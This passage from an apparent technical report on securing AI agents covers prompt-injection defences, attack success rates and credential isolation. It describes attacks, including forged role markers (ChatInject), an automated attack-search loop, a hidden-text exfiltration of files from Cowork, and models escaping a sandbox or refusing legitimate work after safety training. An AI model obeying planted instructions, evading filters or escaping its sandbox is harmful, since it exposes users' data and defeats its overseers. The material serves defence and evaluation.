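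The agent program should replace each secret with a label, such as "accounting token", before it writes the entry, because a secret removed afterwards may already be in a backup. The program can search for the exact values of the secrets it manages and their common encodings. For other secrets it has to rely on patterns, which will miss some. Koc and colleagues had to mask 387 strings that looked like secrets before publishing their collection of ClawHub skills.

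Investigators sometimes need to know whether two log entries involved the same secret. An ordinary hash would show this, but it protects a card number poorly. If the log also contains the card's first six and last four digits, only about 100,000 valid numbers remain, and a computer can try them all in a moment. A keyed hash prevents this as long as the team stores the key away from the log, because nobody can compute the hash without the key.

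The marked keys that Chen and colleagues used in their sandbox can also help after release. A team can leave a fake key among the agent's files and set an alarm for any attempt to use it. False alarms should be rare because no legitimate task needs the key. However, an attacker who takes only real keys won't trigger the alarm.

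## Training and filtering models to resist hostile instructions

A team that finds its agent obeying hostile text can reword the system prompt and test again. Model developers also train the model to give less weight to text from untrusted sources, and add smaller models that inspect what it reads and what it is about to do. These measures have brought some attack success rates below 1%, but a single model's rate can range from 0.1% to 57% depending on the test.

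### The instruction hierarchy

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compared the models of its time to a computer that runs every program in kernel mode, where nothing limits what a program can do. The models gave a sentence from a web page the same authority as one from the developer. Wallace and colleagues proposed levels of privilege like an operating system's, so that a model follows the higher-level instruction when two conflict.

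Researchers have to teach a model these levels by example. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on three levels using artificial examples of conflicts. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, describe a common way to do this kind of training. For the letting agency's agent it would go like this:

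1. The developer gives the model an ordinary repair request and records what it does.
2. The developer adds a hostile instruction to the request and leaves the system prompt and the user's message as they were.
3. Training adjusts the model so that the recorded actions become more likely even with the hostile text present.

The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own actions and receives a reward only if it completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

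*When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that models also learn to trust the system prompt's label from data that wasn't designed to teach this, because the model obeys the system prompt in most recorded conversations. Attackers can exploit that trust, for example by using an attack called ChatInject, which forges the markers of a higher-ranking role inside a tool result. If the agent program itself puts a stranger's text under the user's label, training makes the model more likely to trust that text too.

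Hierarchy training alone can leave a model very vulnerable to hostile instructions. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, to follow an instruction hierarchy. He et al. tried five stock attacks on it, which succeeded in 47% of attempts on average. An automated search for better wording hijacked it in 37 of 40 difficult tasks.

Laboratories now also train models against automated attackers. Google DeepMind (2025) fine-tuned its Gemini models on injections generated by an automated red-teaming system, which tests models by attacking them. OpenAI trained an attacking model called GPT-Red through self-play, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

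### Filters on what comes in and what goes out

An input classifier checks each tool result before the main model acts on it and flags text that looks like an injected instruction. Anthropic runs such classifiers, which it calls probes, in many of its products, according to its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (a system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and risks). Google also uses classifiers, and it adds reminders to the prompt, removes suspicious links, and asks users for confirmation.

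He and colleagues compared several defences that developers can add without retraining the model. They used Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and five standard attacks in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office and travel tasks.

| Defence | What it does | Attempts that succeeded | User's tasks finished under attack | User's tasks finished with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
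| Spotlighting | Marks outside text with delimiters | 29.1% | 43.3% | 57.7% |
| Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | 17.1% | 49.1% | 60.8% |
| PromptGuard | Classifies incoming text | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard | Classifies incoming text | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with the user's request hidden, to see which actions the outside text alone would cause | 3.9% | 37.7% | 54.6% |

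Delimiters hardly helped, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that a text's style can outweigh its label. PromptGuard's effectiveness varied widely by attack. It stopped every attempt using two of the simpler attacks but let through 31% of those using an attack that imitates tool definitions.

The classifiers also discarded any text they flagged in full, including the parts the agent needed, so the model completed fewer tasks under attack than it did with no defence. An attacker who can add one comment to a web page may therefore be able to stop an agent from reading the rest of the page, even without taking control of the agent.

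Other checks look at the proposed action. Claude Code's auto mode, now its default, pairs Anthropic's probes, which check incoming content, with a second classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. An attacker has to get past both. Anthropic reports that auto mode catches about 83% of "overeager" actions, in which the model goes beyond what the user wanted. The figure covers only these actions, so it doesn't measure how well auto mode stops an attacker's instructions.

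This kind of check works best when the user's request is narrow. If an employee asks for a summary of one repair request, a call to email tenants' files clearly doesn't belong. But an employee who says "deal with this morning's requests" may want the agent to write to a contractor. The check also helps little when the attacker's text is in the user's own message, as with the prompt that Anthropic's employee pasted.

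### Attack success rates

Some published attack success rates are the share of single attempts that succeed, while others are the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds.

| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark | 1 / 100 (adaptive) | about 0.1% / 5–6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark | 1 / 10 / 15 | 0.1% / 0.7% / 1.0% |
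| Claude Opus 5 | The same | 1 / 10 / 15 | 0.4% / 3.6% / 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | The same | 1 / 10 / 15 | 0.6% / 4.9% / 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | The same | 15 | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own indirect attacks | 1 | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks by GPT-Red | 1 | about 0.05% |

The GPT-5.6 figures reported by TechRepublic come from different attacks and tasks than the Claude figures, so the two sets can't be ranked against each other. The table is also slightly out of date, because Fable 5.2 replaced Fable 5.1 in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

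Gray Swan, a security firm, built the indirect injection benchmark from 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios. People had written the attacks in public competitions, and the attacks had worked on several models. Within 15 attempts, between 24% and 53% of the attacks succeeded against most models from other companies. Anthropic reports results only for models that the contestants had not targeted, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than its rivals. That is fair for a comparison, but it means that low success rates, such as Fable 5.1's 0.1% (five successes in 7,124 runs), measure resistance to attacks written for other models.

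Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 against better-prepared attackers. Shade, a tool from Gray Swan, practises on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then makes 200 attempts per scenario. The browser attacks came from testing against Opus 4.7, with ten attempts per scenario.

| Setting | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken at least once | The same with filters |
|---|---|---|---|
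| Coding, Shade | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger version of Shade | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer by its screen, Shade | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

(The filters are the probes in the first three rows and the full auto mode in the last.)

Anthropic calls the Shade test deliberately permissive, since real attackers rarely know the target so well and are easier to detect when they make repeated attempts. Even so, the stronger attacker succeeded in 36 of the 40 coding scenarios with the probes running.

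Part of the reason is another safeguard, which passes a request to an older model, Opus 4.8, when a classifier flags it as dangerous hacking. About 64% of requests in the stronger coding test were passed on, and every successful attack came from a response by Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself without a failure. That doesn't show it would have resisted the rest, because the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous attacks. The whole system's rate is the one that matters to users, since either model may answer their requests.

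The weakest setting also changes from model to model. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reports no successful attacks in 200 attempts on a coding task, but a 17.8% success rate on the first attempt when the agent operated a graphical screen. An organisation should look for a rate measured in a setting like its own, and test its own set-up if there isn't one.

### What a hundred attempts add

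If attempts on Opus 4.7 were independent, a 0.1% chance of success on each would give about a 9.5% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). The measured rate was 5–6%.

Most other models show a similar shortfall. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the November 2025 figures for Opus 4.5.

| Model | One attempt | Attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
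|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 15 | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |

The likely explanation is that scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose a benchmark has 100 scenarios. In 92 of them the attack never works, and in the other eight each attempt has a 1 in 80 chance of working. The average success rate for a single attempt is then 0.1%, as with Opus 4.7. After 100 attempts at each scenario, the attack has worked in about 5.7% of them. After 1,000 attempts at each, the figure levels off at 8% because the attack never works in the rest, while the formula for independent attempts predicts 63%.

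The result is favorable for teams running one of the 92 scenarios, but a team that deploys an agent in one of the other eight faces a 72% chance of a break within 100 attempts. The average does not show this risk.

Attackers also learn from refusals, which raises their success rate. The 5–6% attack success rate against Opus 4.7 already includes some of this effect, since the attackers adapted. But that figure covers only 100 attempts, and it could rise with a more patient attacker or a better method.

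### Attackers who adapt

Designers usually test a defence on existing attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) instead tuned attacks to each of 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by a user to get forbidden output), using reinforcement learning, automated search and human attackers, among other methods. The attack success rate exceeded 90% against most of the defences, although the majority were originally reported to have rates near zero.

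He and colleagues describe the search method from that work:

1. One model writes several versions of the hostile text.
2. The agent runs on each version, and a second model judges how close it came to doing what the attacker wanted.
3. The search keeps promising versions of different kinds, and the first model rewrites them.
4. The cycle repeats until an attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

He and colleagues used an attack search on SecOPD, which trains a model to act as if the injection weren't there. Stock attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts on average, but the search hijacked the agent in 12 of 40 tasks, with up to 248 attempts at each. Some of that gap comes from the extra attempts alone, and the 40 tasks were hard. Still, the 0.5% figure by itself would have given a buyer the wrong idea of what a determined attacker could do.

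Training against adaptive attacks helps, but many attacks can still succeed. In Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), one search-based attack on an email agent succeeded 99.8% of the time with Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% with Gemini 2.5, according to SecurityWeek. Both models are now old.

### Why more training attacks can help less

He et al. used two automatic attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, to test the intuition that training a model on more successful attacks makes it harder to attack. Each tool attacked Qwen3-4B on the same 560 practice tasks, and the researchers then retrained the model on the attacks that had worked.

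| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Worst-case hijack rate after retraining | 47.5% (19 of 40) | 27.5% (11 of 40) |

The worst case is the highest rate among three attacks that the model had not seen in training. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, notes that He and colleagues chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected model. The rates therefore apply to known weak spots and are a poor guide to how often an attack would work on an ordinary task.

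He and colleagues repeated the comparison with another training method and another model, Llama-3.1-8B. PISmith's collection gave the worse defence in three of the four settings, and RL-Hammer's did in the other. Outside the headline setting, the two versions differed by only one or two tasks out of 40. The results are good evidence that a bigger collection doesn't guarantee a better defence, but weak evidence that it makes the defence worse.

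The proposed explanation is that once an attack tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it keeps using it. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these only measure differences in wording. RL-Hammer passed its own variety check by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. A model retrained on thousands of versions of one trick may learn to resist few other attacks.

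PIPETTE, He and colleagues' own system, addresses this in two stages. In the first, a language model describes how each successful attack redirects the agent, and the system sorts the descriptions into a list of basic strategies. In the second, the attack tool earns an extra reward for a successful attack that doesn't fit any strategy on the list. This produced 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, the largest of the three collections. Retraining on them with the same method as before gave the best defence, lowering the worst-case rate to 20%, which suggests that a larger collection does no harm when the attacks are varied.

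The second stage trains the agent to make two checks before each action: whether the latest outside text tries to redirect it, and whether the planned tool call serves the user's request. Outside text may supply data for that request but can't authorise a new goal. During training the system also scores each token the model produces:

score = log (probability if told to ignore the injection ÷ probability if told to obey it)

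Training makes a token more likely if it has a positive score, which means the model would favour that token if the hostile text were identified. The developer can give those two instructions only in training, where the position of the injection is known.

In tests by He and colleagues, retraining on the varied attacks accounted for most of the drop in attack success. With forged role markers, retraining alone cut the attack success rate on Qwen3-4B from 46.2% to 3.6%, and adding both the checks and the token scores lowered it to 1.4%. The additions had a larger effect when there was no attack, raising the share of tasks completed from 59.8% to 65.0%.

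The full system also held up better under the search method than earlier defences did:

| Model | Tasks hijacked with no added defence | With an earlier trained defence | With PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 (Meta-SecAlign) | 1 of 40 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28 of 40 | 12 of 40 (SecOPD) | 2 of 40 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 37 of 40 | Not tested | 4 of 40 |

A second search method hijacked between none and two of the 40 tasks on these models.

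These results are strong for small models, but the testing had some large gaps. The attacker made about 250 attempts per task and used a model with only four billion parameters, so a better-funded attacker would probably do better. It also used the search methods' public prompts, with no instructions specific to PIPETTE. *The Attacker Moves Second* broke the 12 defences it tested by tailoring attacks to each, and nobody has yet reported doing that here. He and colleagues ran only one round of attack and retraining, so they couldn't detect weaknesses created by the retraining.

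### Tasks lost to caution

An agent that stops at the first suspicious sentence would have a very low attack success rate but be useless for reading email. Evaluations should therefore report both the attack success rate and how much ordinary work the agent still finishes.

Training a model to resist hostile instructions can make it much worse at ordinary tasks. When He and colleagues used RL-Hammer's attacks to retrain Llama-3.1-8B to copy recorded safe actions, the share of ordinary tasks it completed with no attacker present fell from 40.2% to 15.5%. The model probably learned to give up whenever a document contained a sentence phrased as a command, as many harmless documents do. PIPETTE avoided nearly all of this loss, although under attack the larger Qwen3.6-27B finished 90% of users' tasks instead of 97.5%.

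False alarms from classifiers disrupt legitimate work. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about eight web pages in a million. Across a million such pages, a classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless page in 1,000 would raise about 1,000 false alarms, compared with about eight pages that contained injections. An agent that reads mail from strangers may encounter attacks far more often, which would make the same error rate easier to accept.

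Models face a similar trade-off when the user's own request looks harmful. In tests of hacking-related requests in Claude Code, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Such refusals can block a security engineer who is checking her own company's server. The trade-off isn't fixed, however. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones.

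### Whether a very low rate is enough

In August 2025 the security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote that "we have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks", in a passage that Willison quotes. O'Reilly's *Beyond Prompt Injection* supports work on classifiers and training but objects to the assumption that a robust enough model makes the system safe. It argues that the systems that survive are built to expect that the model will be fooled.

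SecurityWeek defends the more modest goal of making attacks harder and more expensive. Most security works this way. A filter that stops 99 of 100 attacks is still worth having, and many attackers will move on to an easier target. Anthropic holds something close to both views. It calls its model-level defences strong, but says they can never be fully effective and so "can't stand alone".

The disagreement depends largely on how easily an attacker can retry against a particular agent and how much harm one success would do. If the letting agency receives 1,000 hostile repair requests a year and each has a 0.1% chance of working, it should expect about one success a year. If the agent can only sort requests, that success puts one request in the wrong folder, which the agency can tolerate, but if it can email tenants' files, it could expose the files of everyone in a building.

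Retrying can also be easier than Anthropic's remarks about real attackers suggest. The agency's agent is private, so a stranger has to practise on it where somebody may notice. But anyone can buy Claude Code, test attacks on it at home until one works, and then send that version to thousands of developers. Such an attacker needs only one version to succeed, and the stronger Shade attacker found at least one that did in 36 of 40 coding scenarios, even with the probes on.

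Schneier's statement is therefore still right if "secure" means that an attacker can't get through. It is a poor guide to choosing a model, since attack success rates within 15 attempts on the same benchmark range from 1% to 53%. A lower rate is worth seeking in any agent that reads strangers' text, but it doesn't justify letting that agent do something its owner couldn't accept happening even once.

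## Keeping secrets and dangerous powers out of the model's reach

An agent can't leak a key that neither its model nor its commands can read. It can still do work that requires the key if a separate program, called a credential broker, holds the key and makes the request. (A credential is a secret that proves who is making a request.) Developers can keep dangerous powers from an agent in a similar way. For example, if the operating system stops the agent's commands from opening a file, instructions in an email can't override that restriction.

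### A key the agent never sees

With a broker, the skill that announces software releases could work like this:

1. The model returns a call to a tool named post_announcement, with the version number and a summary of the changes.
2. The agent program forwards the call to the broker, which runs outside the agent's environment. It adds a session token, a temporary value that identifies this session and works only at the broker.
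3. The broker checks the call against its rules. For example, this session may post in the release channel up to three times a day.
4. The broker fetches the chat service's key from a vault (an encrypted store), puts it in the request's header and sends the request.
5. The chat service replies. The broker removes anything that repeats the key and returns only "posted" or a short error code.
6. The agent program adds that result to the context window.

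The key now exists only in the vault, in the broker's memory and at the chat service. In the original version, it also reached the model's provider and the session record. Without the cleaning in step 5, an error message that repeated the header could still send the key to both.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes this arrangement in the company's hosted agents. In an earlier design, code the model wrote ran in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker using an injection only had to persuade the model to read its own environment. Now a proxy receives the session's token, fetches the matching credential from a vault and calls the outside service, so even the agent program never receives the credential.

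TRM Labs, which analyses cryptocurrency transactions, built a broker that lets existing tools work almost unchanged. The agent makes its usual request with a placeholder instead of the key, and the broker swaps in the real key as the request leaves. Such a broker has to check the destination before the swap. Otherwise an attacker could get the agent to send the placeholder to the attacker's server and receive the real key.

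A broker can check the content of a request as well as its destination. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains how the hosted version of Claude Code uses Git, which developers use to record and share code changes. Git logs in to a proxy with a credential that works only there. The proxy confirms that the agent is sending changes to the permitted branch, then attaches the real GitHub token.

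### Rewriting the instruction

The skill's text has to change too:

| Leaky version | Rewritten version |
|---|---|
| Read the chat service's API key from the configuration file. Use this key in the header of the request that posts the message. | Call post_announcement with the version number and a summary of the changes. If the login fails, tell the user and stop. Don't look for a key or ask for one. |

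The tool's definition must not include a field for the key, because a required field would lead the model to look for a value to fill it. It doesn't need a field for the channel either. The broker sets the channel, so a misled model can't choose another one.

The last two sentences of the rewritten version cover a failed login, when a model might look for another way to finish the job. Anthropic has seen its models escape a sandbox to complete a task. Those sentences are only a reminder, but it matters little whether the model follows them if it can't get the key.

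Auth0 rewrites a Slack skill in much the same way, replacing text that contained the token with an instruction to call a slack_send tool with a channel and a message. Auth0 rejects the common shortcut of keeping the token and adding "Never reveal this token to users", because an injection may bypass that rule.

After the rewrite, the team still has to replace the old key, because an agent that finds a working copy in an old transcript can bypass the broker.

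### Environment variables, short-lived tokens and brokers

Auth0's slack_send tool reads its token from an environment variable, a named value that the operating system gives a program when it starts, so the token stays out of the prompt. Auth0 argues that a secret can safely be on the agent's machine, and even be read by the same process, as long as it never enters the context window.

That works for an agent whose only tools send messages, but not for one that can run commands, because a program normally passes its environment variables to every program it starts. Each command the agent runs therefore receives a copy of the token. If the agent runs the standard command that prints all environment variables, the agent program adds the output, including the token, to the context window. Removing the token from the commands' environment may not be enough if the token stays on the same machine,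 as the attack on GitHub's Copilot agent showed.

Claude Code has a setting that removes chosen environment variables from sandboxed commands and stops those commands from reading chosen files. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in tool for reading files follows separate permission rules, so a developer who hides a key file from commands has to also block it in those rules.

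Short-lived tokens are a compromise between storing a key in a variable and having a broker make the agent's calls. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) describes a broker that uses a long-lived key to obtain a temporary token for one task, such as posting in one Slack channel within the next 60 seconds. The agent then calls the service directly with that token.

| | Environment variable | Short-lived token | Broker that makes the request |
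|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent's commands may be able to read | The long-lived key | A temporary token for the service | A session token for the broker |
| What a thief can do with a copy | Anything the key allows, until somebody revokes it | Whatever the task allows, for seconds or minutes | Make requests that the broker permits, until the session ends |
| What the service has to support | Nothing special | Temporary tokens with narrow permissions | Nothing special |
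| Main drawback | Weak protection if the agent runs commands | The agent still holds a working credential | Every request takes an extra step, and a broker failure stops them all |

Hartman recommends short-lived tokens wherever the service can issue them, as the large cloud providers and GitHub can. His document is a personal proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, and it expired in September 2026 without becoming a standard. agentgateway (2026), which makes the kind of gateway Hartman ranks second, objects that a temporary token is still a reusable secret inside a system nobody trusts with secrets, so a shorter lifetime reduces the exposure but doesn't eliminate it.

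The objection is sound for an attack in progress, because a hijacked agent can do a lot of damage in 60 seconds. Short lifetimes protect much better against forgotten copies, since a token that expired last week is harmless if a colleague finds it in a transcript today. Hartman also proposes tying each token to a private key that signs every request, so that a stolen token is useless by itself. But a thief who can read the agent's memory may get both the token and the key, and a hijacked agent can sign the attacker's requests without either being stolen.

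agentgateway goes too far in claiming that its design leaves nothing on the agent's side worth stealing. The agent still needs some way to prove to the broker which session it belongs to, and whoever controls that session can make the requests the broker permits. The broker's real advantage is that it can inspect every request and refuse it.

A broker also gathers many keys in one place. Hartman describes a March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a gateway that holds companies' keys for dozens of AI providers. Attackers added a credential-stealing program to the packages users install, and by an estimate he cites, the wider campaign affected about 500,000 corporate identities. He presents the attack as an argument for his broker, even though LiteLLM was itself a central store of keys. His design reduces the danger by splitting the broker into one part that decides on requests without touching credentials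 and another that only delivers credentials. Hartman acknowledges that an attacker who takes over the delivering part can still intercept keys as it uses them.

Products can mix these methods. NVIDIA's OpenShell, a sandbox for agents, attaches the AI model's key outside the sandbox but supplies environment variables inside it for other services, such as GitHub. If a product is said to "inject credentials", buyers should ask which credentials it injects and where it injects them.

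### MCP's rules for tokens

The Model Context Protocol's current specification dates from 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes it as the largest revision since launch. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets these rules for remote servers that require a login:

- The agent program must name the server for which it wants a token, and the server must reject tokens issued for any other.
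- The token travels in a request header. It must never appear in the query part of a web address, where a server might log it.
- The agent program must not send a server any token from elsewhere, and the server must not accept or pass one on.

Suppose a project-planning server also reads the user's files from a storage service. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the server to get a separate token from the storage service instead of forwarding the one it received from the agent program. If servers could forward tokens, someone who stole one might be able to use it at several services. The storage service's logs could also name the wrong caller, as Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* points out.

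These rules restrict where a token works, but authorisation is still optional, and the specification recommends short-lived tokens without requiring them. It also says that servers running on the user's machine should take credentials from the environment. If the agent can run commands on that machine, those commands have to be isolated from the server.

Permissions can also build up over a session. The specification recommends starting with few and requesting more when a task needs them. But when the agent program requests more, it is supposed to include the old ones so that earlier tools keep working. An agent that read a calendar in the morning and deleted files at noon may hold both permissions all afternoon. Starting a new session with a new token for each unrelated task would avoid this but would require more logins.

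*Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), published by the US National Security Agency two months before the revision, criticised the protocol for leaving token expiry, revocation and audit logs largely to developers. The July text requires some programs to replace their refresh tokens regularly, but much of the criticism still applies because login is optional and token expiry is only recommended.

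### Asking the user for a secret

Sometimes the user has the key and the server needs it. If the agent asks for the key in the chat, as the buy-anything skill does with card numbers, it enters the context window. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) forbids servers to ask for passwords, keys or payment details through a form in the agent program. They have to send the user to a web page instead:

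1. The model calls a tool, and the server replies that it first needs something from the user. The reply includes a web address.
2. The agent program shows which server is asking and the full address. It may open the page only if the user agrees, and in a window that neither the program nor the model can inspect.
3. The user types the key into the page.
4. The server checks that this is the same user who started the request, then stores the key under that user's identity.
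5. The agent program repeats the original call, and the server uses the stored key. The program learns that the user agreed to open the page, but not what the user typed.

An attacker could start a request on their own account and send the resulting link to someone else. If the victim then connected their file storage, a server that skipped the check in step 4 would attach that storage to the attacker's account.

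This method keeps the secret from the model and the agent program, but the server still receives it. A malicious server can collect keys through a convincing page. The user has to recognise the page's address, so the program must display it in full. A malicious server can also break the rule against asking for passwords through a form. That rule applies only to MCP servers, so a skill like buy-anything can still ask for card numbers in the chat.

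### Files, processes and networks

Hiding keys is of limited use if a hijacked agent can read everything else on the computer. In May 2026, Anthropic described how it confines agents in three of its products:

| Product | Where commands run | What they can reach |
|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Files from that session, and none on the user's computer |
| Claude Code, with its sandbox on | The developer's own machine, under limits set by the operating system | They can read files widely and write in the project folder; network access is off until someone allows an address |
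| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine, which acts as a separate computer inside the user's computer | A folder that the user selects, the agent's settings folder and approved addresses |

File isolation limits what commands can read or change. Cowork can share a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. A shortcut inside the shared folder can point to a file outside it, so the program that enforces these limits has to check where a shortcut leads before allowing access.

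Process isolation prevents commands from seeing or interfering with other programs. Cowork's virtual machine has its own list of running programs, so a debugging command like the one that exposed an API key on another program's command line would list only programs running inside the virtual machine. The user's stored credentials stay outside it, in the computer's keychain. For each session, the virtual machine receives a token that has limited permissions and can be revoked without affecting the user's own login.

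Network isolation limits where commands can send data. It has to be combined with file isolation. A command with free access to the network can upload any file it can read, and a command that can change any file could rewrite the agent program's settings to give itself network access on the next run.

Claude Code's sandbox would make the theft in Anthropic's pasted-prompt exercise much harder. Commands may still be able to read the credentials file by default, but they couldn't send its contents to an address that nobody had approved. However, if a command fails inside the sandbox, the model can request to run it again outside. In the ordinary mode, the user must approve this unless an earlier rule already allows the command. A developer who once approved every use of a download tool may therefore have approved its use outside the sandbox too. A strict mode removes the option to rerun commands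 outside the sandbox.

Cowork originally had no such exit, because the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine and no outside program could grant an exception. Anthropic later moved the agent loop outside, because the product was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Commands still run inside the virtual machine. Anthropic judges the loss of security minimal. That is plausible for commands, but local MCP servers also moved outside, and users now have to trust them as much as any other software they install.

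### Every function behind an allowed domain

In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a preview, the security company PromptArmor reported that files could be stolen from Cowork through Anthropic's own API. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a user who connects a folder of property documents and uploads a file that looks like a skill. Hidden text in the file leads the agent to upload a loan estimate with the attacker's API key, and the agent doesn't need anyone's approval at any point.

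PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a small model, for the main demonstration, but a similar attack succeeded against Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most resistant model. According to PromptArmor, the researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the weakness in claude.ai before Cowork existed, and Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it.

Anthropic's fix, the proxy that accepts only the session's own token, also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere for the agent. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's, and only the virtual machine has a record of which token is its own.

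Allowing a domain gives an agent access to every function reachable there. A developer who allows GitHub so that an agent can download code may also have allowed it to post public comments. Allowing a file-storage service may let the agent upload to any customer's account. For each allowed domain, the developer should ask what a stranger with their own account there could receive through it.

A safer rule names the account and the operation as well as the domain, such as "download from this project with this session's token". This is harder to enforce because most web traffic is encrypted, and a simple filter can read the domain but not the account or the operation. The proxy has to decrypt each request to check it, so it handles everything the agent sends and becomes a target itself. In Anthropic's experience, a filter the company had built itself failed, while widely used isolation software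 did not.

### When approval helps

Claude Code originally relied on people to stop dangerous commands, but users approved about 93% of its permission prompts. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced the number of prompts by 84% because commands run inside the sandbox no longer needed approval.

The 84% measures the reduction in permission prompts, not attacks prevented. The reduction would improve safety if people read the remaining 16 of every 100 prompts more carefully, but Anthropic gives no approval rate for those. In the best case, the sandbox removed only prompts that people would have approved anyway. All seven refusals in the original 100 would then be among the 16, so users would have reason to refuse almost half of the prompts they saw and would probably pay attention to them. This is only an illustration, because the 84% and the refusal rate come from different groups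 of users.

Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to watching for trouble. It worries that watching for trouble will fail as agents write longer commands and work in groups, because problems will be harder for a person to notice.

Approval still helps when requests are rare enough that people read them and simple enough that people can judge them. "Send this contract to this address" meets that standard if the agent program shows the real file and recipient. A long shell command may meet it for a programmer but not for a typical Cowork user, which is why Anthropic gave Cowork a fixed boundary. Approval is also useful when the agent asks to cross its boundary, for example to contact a new domain, because the request is a sign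 that something has changed.

Hartman's proposal sorts requests by risk. A program approves routine requests at once. Unusual ones go to the person responsible for the agent, and the system refuses them if nobody answers within five minutes. For destructive ones, the approver must also use a physical security key or similar device. To keep approvers alert, the system limits how many requests an agent can make and occasionally tests approvers by presenting a harmless request as suspicious.

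In Hartman's design, a hijacked agent could still persuade the person who approves its requests. Each request includes the agent's written reason. Hartman forbids the automatic check to consider this reason, because a hijacked agent could write something persuasive, and he concludes that this removes the risk entirely. But the human approver also sees the reason. Showing the approver only the facts that the program can verify would close this gap.

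### What a confined agent can still do

A broker attaches the key to every request that meets its rules, including one that an attacker chose. A hijacked release agent could announce a version that doesn't exist, or paste a confidential file into the summary, while the key stayed safe in the vault. Without rules about what a request may contain, the broker is another confused deputy, like the compiler that overwrote Tymshare's billing records.

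Narrower permissions reduce the damage. Sweeney's July 2026 proposal to the same standards body would tie each of an agent's tokens to specific operations and resources. The broker could likewise accept only a version number and build the announcement from notes that the team has already approved. This would give an attacker little control over the text, but it would also stop the model from writing a good summary, which may have been the reason to use an agent.

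Anthropic warns against relying on narrow permissions alone, because this requires the developer to know what a model can't do with a limited token. For example, somebody could use a token that can only create new agent sessions to start an unrestricted one. Some tasks also need broad access. An agent that reorganises a folder has to be able to change the files in it, so Cowork's virtual machine protects the rest of the computer but not that folder. A backup would help more there than a stricter sandbox. Permissions also may not keep a confidential file out of an announcement, because the agent is allowed to read the file and write the announcement, and the harm comes from moving data from one to the other.

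### What the barriers cost

Someone often has to switch the protection on. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. On Linux it needs extra software, and on Windows it works only inside a Linux subsystem. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default, so a company that requires the sandbox has to change that setting too. Pluto Security tested Anthropic's hosted agents and found that the network controls held up well, but that the default setting allows unrestricted internet access.

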